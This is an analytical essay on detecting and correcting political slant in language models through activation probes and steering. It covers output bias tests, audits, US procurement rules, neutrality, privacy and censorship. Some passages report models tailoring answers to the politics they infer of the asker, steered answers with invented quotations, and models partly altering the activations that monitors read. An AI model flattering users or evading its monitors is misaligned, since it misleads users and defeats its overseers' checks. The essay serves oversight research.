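Kabir and colleagues argue that Llama refuses because it lacks the internal features for conservative positions. On average, a statement activated about 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama, and switching off a small set of political features in Gemma made it refuse more often. They use the term "ideological depth" for the combination of rich political features and reliable steering.

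However, part of the difference in feature counts may come from the autoencoders, which were trained separately, with Llama's trained on the base version of the model. Llama's refusals could also result from training to avoid contentious subjects, if shifting its activations toward the political right triggers that avoidance. Switching off political features may cause refusals because it damages the model, which could be tested by switching off equally active features unrelated to politics.

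The harder direction to steer a model can depend on the language. In the multilingual experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, steering left spoiled many more Turkish answers than steering right, and the reverse was true for Romanian. An operator cannot assume that using the same strength in both directions treats both sides equally, and has to measure the effects separately for each side, model and language.

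### Correction after an alarm

Constant steering also changes answers that were balanced to begin with. An obvious alternative is to steer only when the monitor raises an alarm. If the score is s and the operator wants it to be c, the smallest change to an activation h that achieves this is

new h = h − ((s − c) ÷ ‖w‖²) · w

where w is the probe's weight vector. Ablation is the same formula with c = 0. For the activation that scored 0.4, a target of 0.1 means subtracting the weights exactly once. The result is (0.7, 0.7, −1.1), which scores 0.1.

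None of these political studies tested a system that corrects the output in response to a monitor's alarm, so the evidence on such systems is indirect. Kim and colleagues, Tam and Zhang shifted activations whether or not a monitor would have flagged the answer, and Nadeem and colleagues used a fixed strength.

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could correct factual errors that a probe detects. It used 500 trivia questions and seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Logistic probes learned to distinguish activations that led to right answers from those that led to wrong ones. The researchers computed the difference between the two groups' average activations and added multiples of it at one layer, just before the model began its answer. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any model at any of the six strengths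 tested.

This result may not carry over to politics. Steering cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, whereas most models can already write from either political side. The probes were also weak, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and Roy and colleagues steered only one layer at one token. It is odd that steering corrected none of the roughly 180 to 450 wrong answers from each model, because if it had changed many of them, a few should have become right by luck. Steering may have left most answers unchanged or garbled them. The study still shows that successful detection does not guarantee that steering along a related direction will fix the problem.

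The evidence that steering can change the text is better for political slant, but an operator who corrects slant this way can no longer use the probe's score to check whether the correction worked. The correction sets that score to the target, whatever the model goes on to write. A probe at a later layer would be a somewhat more independent check, and readers who see only the finished text would be better still.

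The steered model should not check its own answers either. In Zhang's experiment, steering changed which statements Llama-2 labelled liberal or conservative. If a system steers a model to the right and then asks it whether its answer is balanced, the steering may have changed how the model judges balance as well as what it writes.

An alarm may also come too late. It takes several slanted sentences to raise the average score, and by then the model is already basing its next words partly on them. Steering from that point could produce an answer that argues for one side and then abruptly for the other, like the self-contradictory statement on same-sex marriage. To avoid this, the system would have to delete the flagged passage and generate it again.

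False alarms do more harm when they change the text. With the monitor from the earlier example, which raised 58,500 alarms on a million answers, automatic steering would alter 49,500 answers that were not slanted. If one in fifty steered answers contained an invented quotation, the system would add 1,170 of them, 990 in answers that needed no correction. That rate is made up because Tam does not report how often quotations appeared, but an operator would need the real figure before switching such a system on.

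Some correct alarms should not lead to steering. If a user asks for a speech by a conservative senator, the probe should give the speech a high score, but steering would spoil the answer. The score doesn't indicate what the user requested, so the system would also need to take the request into account.

An operator could instead have the unsteered model rewrite the flagged answer, since Llama-2 wrote the most neutral versions in Zhang's rewriting task without steering. A fair test would compare steering, rewriting and no correction on the same flagged answers, including false alarms and answers to requests for partisan text. Readers who did not know which method produced each answer could judge its balance, while others checked its facts and quotations.

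## What probe readings can and cannot do for oversight

A probe can help people oversee a model even if nobody uses it to change the model's answers. Its readings could inform the model's developer, an outside auditor or a public authority that buys AI systems. These users have different access to the model and face different consequences when a reading is wrong. They can also use output-based tests, which need only prompts and answers, so a probe is worth the extra access only if it reveals something those tests miss.

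### Testing the answers

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, plus a mild and an emotionally charged question from each political side. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 1, checking whether it dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, presents political opinions as the tested model's own, favours one side in its coverage, or refuses to engage without good reason.

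The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Even the reference answers that OpenAI prepared to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. From a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, the company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. If that estimate is right, at least 99% of the alarms from a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would be false, even if it caught every biased answer.

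Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair approaching the same topic from opposing sides. Its main measure is whether a model answers both equally helpfully. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and two Claude models scored between 94% and 97%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. The comparison is rough because some models ran with their developers' standing instructions, called system prompts, and others ran without them, and Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change how even-handed a model is.

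Both companies used a grader that was also one of the models under test. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases. In a similar exercise, human raters agreed 85% of the time. The models may apply the grading rules more consistently than people do, but they may also miss the same things.

The two tests can score the same behaviour differently. A model that enthusiastically supports whatever view its user expresses could do well on Anthropic's main measure because it treats both sides equally, but OpenAI's grader would penalise it for amplifying the user's stance.

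### What a probe could add

Neither test shows why a model answered as it did, which matters because a model's answers can depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* includes a test of six models on the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, the models answered more like Democrats on 70 to 77% of these questions. This share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

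Introducing the asker as an academic who audits AI models changed each model's share by at most five percentage points. When asked to describe who was probably asking an ordinary test question, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. The study concludes that a single questionnaire result mixes the model's own tendency, its adjustment to the asker it infers, and the political balance of the questions.

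These descriptions of the asker do not prove that the inference shaped the answers, since a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. A probe could provide better evidence. Researchers would need to fit it to conversations in which users reveal their politics in many different ways, because a probe trained only on "As a conservative Republican" might detect only those words. They could then apply it to test questions from an unidentified asker. If the probe classified the asker as a Democrat, and if shifting the activations along the probe's direction changed the answers, the explanation would be much stronger.

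None of the political probes fitted to politicians' names, tweets or statements written on request has passed such a test. Tam interprets her partisan direction as part of the model's representation of its user. Her steering experiments show that the direction affects the text, but they did not vary who was asking, so they do not show that the model uses it to represent users.

A left-right probe would also miss some faults that output tests catch. If a model helps liberals and politely refuses the same help to conservatives, the refusal may contain no slant for the probe to detect. If the model writes a detailed essay for one party and a weak one for the other, the two essays could get equally strong scores with opposite signs.

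Probes and output tests also share some limits. Both depend on the topics chosen, and the main examples of each concentrate on American politics. A probe trained on statements that GPT-4o wrote may reflect how that model portrays left and right, much as an automated grader does. Using both methods therefore doesn't guarantee two independent measurements.

### Developers

A model's developer already has its activations and can compare them with real conversations and test results. Suppose a new version's even-handedness score falls from 95% to 88%. A well-tested probe for the user's politics could show whether the drop occurs mainly in conversations where the model has inferred that the user is conservative. The developer could then look for the cause in the training data. A slant probe could also select conversations for people to read.

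If the developer uses the score only to select conversations for review, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and output tests may still reveal slanted answers that the probe missed. Errors do more harm if the developer uses the score to block answers. If the developer also trains the model to get better scores, the score is no longer an independent check on whether the model's answers have improved.

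A low probe score cannot prove that a model is neutral, because models can partly alter the activations that a monitor reads, as Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*. The developer still needs people to read a sample of the answers that the probe did not flag.

### Outside auditors

An auditor can learn a good deal about a model through its public interface alone. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic to rate the long-term effects of 40 actions by recent US administrations and 15 hypothetical reforms. Each configuration rated all 55 items twice a day for 30 days, starting in September 2026, which produced 16,500 ratings.

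Two configurations asked on the same day disagreed about whether an action was good or bad in only about 4% of cases. But Vasilyev found three changes in the services that shifted the ratings but were barely visible, if at all, in the interface. For instance, on five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral ratings. An outsider can detect such a shift by asking the same questions repeatedly, but usually cannot tell whether the company changed the model, its instructions or something else.

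Activations could help an auditor narrow down the cause of a shift in a model's output. If the same text produced the same activations before and after the shift, the model itself probably had not changed, and the auditor could look at its instructions or search tools instead. The auditor would need activations from both dates, so the company would have to keep records of them or old versions of the model.

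With an open-weight model, an auditor can run all of this without the developer's help. Tam chose Llama for this reason. With a closed model, the auditor can feed its published answers to an open model and probe that one. The experiments with transcripts suggest that this works for reading text, but it does not show what the closed model computed. To find that out, the auditor needs the company to provide activations or run the auditor's probe on its own computers.

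Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. It remains unclear whether those evaluators will see activations. Even if they do, they would need labelled test texts and a way to confirm that they are examining the version of the model the public uses.

An auditor should exhaust the simpler methods before negotiating for access to a model's activations. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes that many studies of political bias still rely on multiple-choice questions or agreement ratings with a single prompt. Anyone with access to the chatbot can repeat the questions with different stated identities, which shows whether the model adjusts its answers but not the mechanism behind the change.

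An auditor's mistakes are more public than a developer's. A wrong finding of bias can damage a company's reputation or feed a political campaign against it, and a wrong finding of neutrality can reassure millions of users. An auditor with access to a thousand attention heads could also, deliberately or not, pick one whose readings support the result they want. To prevent this, auditors can fix the probe, the threshold and the test texts before seeing any scores from the model they are auditing.

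### Public authorities

The United States has gone furthest in making political neutrality a condition of government purchases. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the order directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

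In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a set of instructions that applies to language models. National security systems are exempt, though compliance is encouraged, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

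Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, materials for users and a way to report problems. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* lists other items that agencies may request, including information about training and evaluations. Neither list includes activation readings. CDO Magazine reports that OMB also tells agencies that, where practicable, they should not request sensitive technical data such as model weights.

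Agencies were still putting the order into effect in October 2026:

| Agency | Date | What the rules ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | May 2026 | Implementation of the OMB memo |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | October 2026 | Documents and testing methods on request; the government may test models itself |
| Department of Defense | October 2026 | Documents chosen for each purchase; a reply within 15 business days to notices about suspect answers |

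In March, the GSA, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed requiring contractors to ensure that their systems did not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms*. The version issued in the autumn is less strict and asks for "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that this version took effect before the formal rulemaking had finished.

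However, the GSA clause keeps the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that ideological content could mean very different things to different people. If an agency used a probe for these tests, it would get an exact score for a term the contract doesn't define.

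The Pentagon's guidance, covered by Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, supplies contract language that buyers can adapt. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that officials may ask about training, evaluations and content moderation, depending on the risk. A vendor could submit probe results as one of its evaluations, but the published descriptions of the guidance mention no requirement to do so.

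The rules might still require a vendor to disclose that it uses a probe. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* quotes a passage from the OMB memo that covers companies that resell or adapt another developer's model. These companies may have to disclose the "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters" they add. A probe that blocks political answers would plausibly count as a classifier or filter.

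A probe reading would be weak evidence of a violation. The order concerns what developers intentionally build in, and a score does not show what anyone intended. Tam thinks the partisan structure she found probably results from ordinary design choices rather than an intent to polarise. A model that can write a convincing speech for either party also needs some internal way to distinguish the parties, so finding a partisan direction does not show that the model's answers favour a side. An answer's score also does not show whether the user asked for a partisan text, which the order allows.

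Errors can have serious consequences for vendors, because OMB wants agencies to make compliance a condition of payment and to be able to end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. An authority that set a threshold at zero could penalise a vendor for a model like Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored on the Republican side in *The Neutral Mask* although Tam described its answers as balanced. It would be better to use probe readings to select answers for people to examine, and to base the decision on the answers themselves.

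Weak oversight is also a problem. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too little. A vendor that fits and runs its own probe is still evaluating itself, so the authority would need either its own test or an independent auditor who can repeat the vendor's test.

### Who decides what is neutral

A probe reading is useful in a dispute about bias only if the parties agree on what score a neutral answer should get. They may disagree because they want different things from a model. Suppose that liberal passages score −0.1, conservative passages score 0.1, and an answer's score is the average of its passages:

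| Aim | Share of liberal passages | Target score |
|---|---|---|
| Balance: equal space for both sides | 50% | 0 |
| Representation: space in proportion to public opinion, here 60% liberal | 60% | −0.02 |
| Accuracy: the evidence supports the liberal side on three of four points | 75% | −0.05 |

On another topic, public opinion and the evidence could both favour conservatives, which would make the last two targets positive. No single threshold can serve all three aims, and more activation data would not show which aim is right.

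The companies and the government combine these aims in different ways. OpenAI calls its goal objectivity. Anthropic asks for factual accuracy on every topic and for several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but concedes that political bias has no agreed definition. The executive order requires both truthfulness and neutrality but does not make clear what a model should do when the evidence supports one party's claim.

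Kim and colleagues also distinguish balance from fairness. Some researchers want models to represent a broad range of views, while others think fairness should shift power away from oppressive institutions and towards underrepresented groups. On the second view, a perfectly balanced answer might still be unfair.

Vasilyev's ratings show how the aims conflict. Vasilyev asked the chatbots to judge each presidential action on empirical evidence rather than politics. On a scale from −5 to 5, their average rating was 2.65 for the Obama administration's actions, 2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second. Someone who wants balance will see a strong slant, while someone who wants accuracy has to ask whether the ratings are right. The agreement among the chatbots doesn't settle that, because they may have learned from similar texts. Vasilyev also selected the actions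 with Claude's help, and that selection may have affected the averages.

The same question comes up outside the United States. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu et al., 2026) avoids a universal left-right scale by testing how nine models respond to 4,600 posts from government and opposition politicians in 23 countries. Most of the models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. This would count as bias if a neutral model must support all sides equally, but many people would reject that rule for a war.

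Asking the public is another way to set the zero point. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers. Because both groups agreed, the result is hard to dismiss as partisan. But studies of perception measure what readers consider fair, and readers can be wrong about the facts. OpenAI has also held feedback sessions with users and organisations from across the political spectrum, according to its *Intellectual freedom by design*. These sessions broaden the range of opinions the company hears, but it still decides what to do with them.

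The zero points of output tests are just as open to dispute. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight models in 14 languages and varied the instructions, answer format and order of options. These choices strongly affected where a model landed. The study also worked out how the test calculates its scores and found that, with the paper's method of averaging, a model that answers at random lands in the exact centre. A probe score near zero is similarly ambiguous, because the answer may be balanced or have no political content.

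The Political Compass's statements have hardly changed since 2001, but opinions on many issues have, so we shouldn't expect its centre to match the views of the average citizen in any particular country today. The same applies to a probe calibrated on texts that a panel considered neutral years earlier.

Operators can state which aim they chose, who selected the neutral texts and when. They can also report how many answers would count as slanted under other reasonable zero points. If a result holds under all of them, the dispute about neutrality matters less for that result.

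### Political opinions as personal data

A probe applied to a user's messages can estimate that person's politics. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions. Exceptions include explicit consent and information the person has clearly made public. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the protection for sensitive data covers inferred traits. In a 2023 case about Meta, it ruled that the protection applies even when the information is incorrect. A company therefore probably could not defend a political score by arguing that its probe is often wrong.

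A model may be able to guess how a user votes when he mentions his pickup truck while asking about gun control. Unlike a member of Congress who tweets about a bill, that user has not made a political opinion public. A company that stores the guess with his account creates a record that someone could leak, sell or demand in court.

Scoring the model's answers instead of the user's messages reduces the problem but does not remove it. If a model adapts its answers to the user's politics, a conservative score on the answer may reveal a conservative user. Output tests raise the same concern when companies run them on real conversations, as OpenAI did to estimate how common bias is.

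Developers can do much of the testing with invented users and paired prompts, which involve no personal data. If they need to measure real traffic, they can remove identities, calculate totals and delete the individual scores. This greatly lowers the risk, though the company still processes the scores briefly and may need a legal basis to do so.

### Censorship and hidden slant

Kim and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that malicious actors or companies selling AI products could use their methods to deliver deliberately biased answers. They also mention monitoring political discussion on social media without consent. A government or platform could run a probe over millions of posts and hide those that score as opposition views. The probe's errors would also hide some posts that were not political.

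Steering could slant a chatbot's answers without users noticing. A small shift might leave each answer plausible while moving the average over millions of conversations. In Tam's experiments, steered answers also came with invented quotations that made them look better supported. Companies can already slant a model through training or a system prompt. But outsiders can read a leaked system prompt, while they would have to run experiments to learn what a steering direction is for, because it is a list of numbers.

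Kim and colleagues say that ethical responsibility ultimately lies with the users and organisations that deploy these models, and they call for safeguards and guidelines. They also argue that open research lets others study the technology and monitor its effects. Publication helps outsiders recognise the method, but people whose posts a platform hides have no say in how it deploys the probe, so guidelines that depend on the deployer's goodwill give them little protection. Independent inspections and legal limits on political profiling would protect them better.

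### How much to disclose

Kim and colleagues present their method as an auditing tool that lets users monitor the political perspectives a model adopts. Most users of commercial chatbots cannot do this because they have no access to the activations. Tam calls this lack of transparency the core concern and notes that the mechanism is invisible to the hundreds of millions of people who use such systems daily. Unless companies disclose their monitors, users also cannot know whether a monitor blocked or changed an answer because of a political score.

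*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, which Tam cites, describes a 2024 prototype that disclosed readings to users. Beside the conversation, it showed what the chatbot had inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and users could change those inferences. A political version could show a user that the chatbot has classified her as a Republican and let her correct the classification.

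A dashboard must compute a political label before displaying it, which creates sensitive data that privacy law protects. Users might also take the label as a fact about themselves or as proof that the answer is biased, when it may reflect only their writing style. A political dashboard should therefore be off unless a user asks for it, and show how often the probe is wrong.

Companies also have reasons not to publish everything about a monitor. Someone who knows a probe's weights and threshold can rewrite a text until it passes, and a company may legitimately want to keep details of its model secret. Neither reason justifies hiding that a monitor exists, what it is supposed to detect or what happens after an alarm. Companies could publish these facts together with the training labels, the source of the zero point and the error rates for each political side, and give auditors the weights and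 thresholds under a confidentiality agreement. Auditors could then repeat the published measurements and report whether they got the same results.
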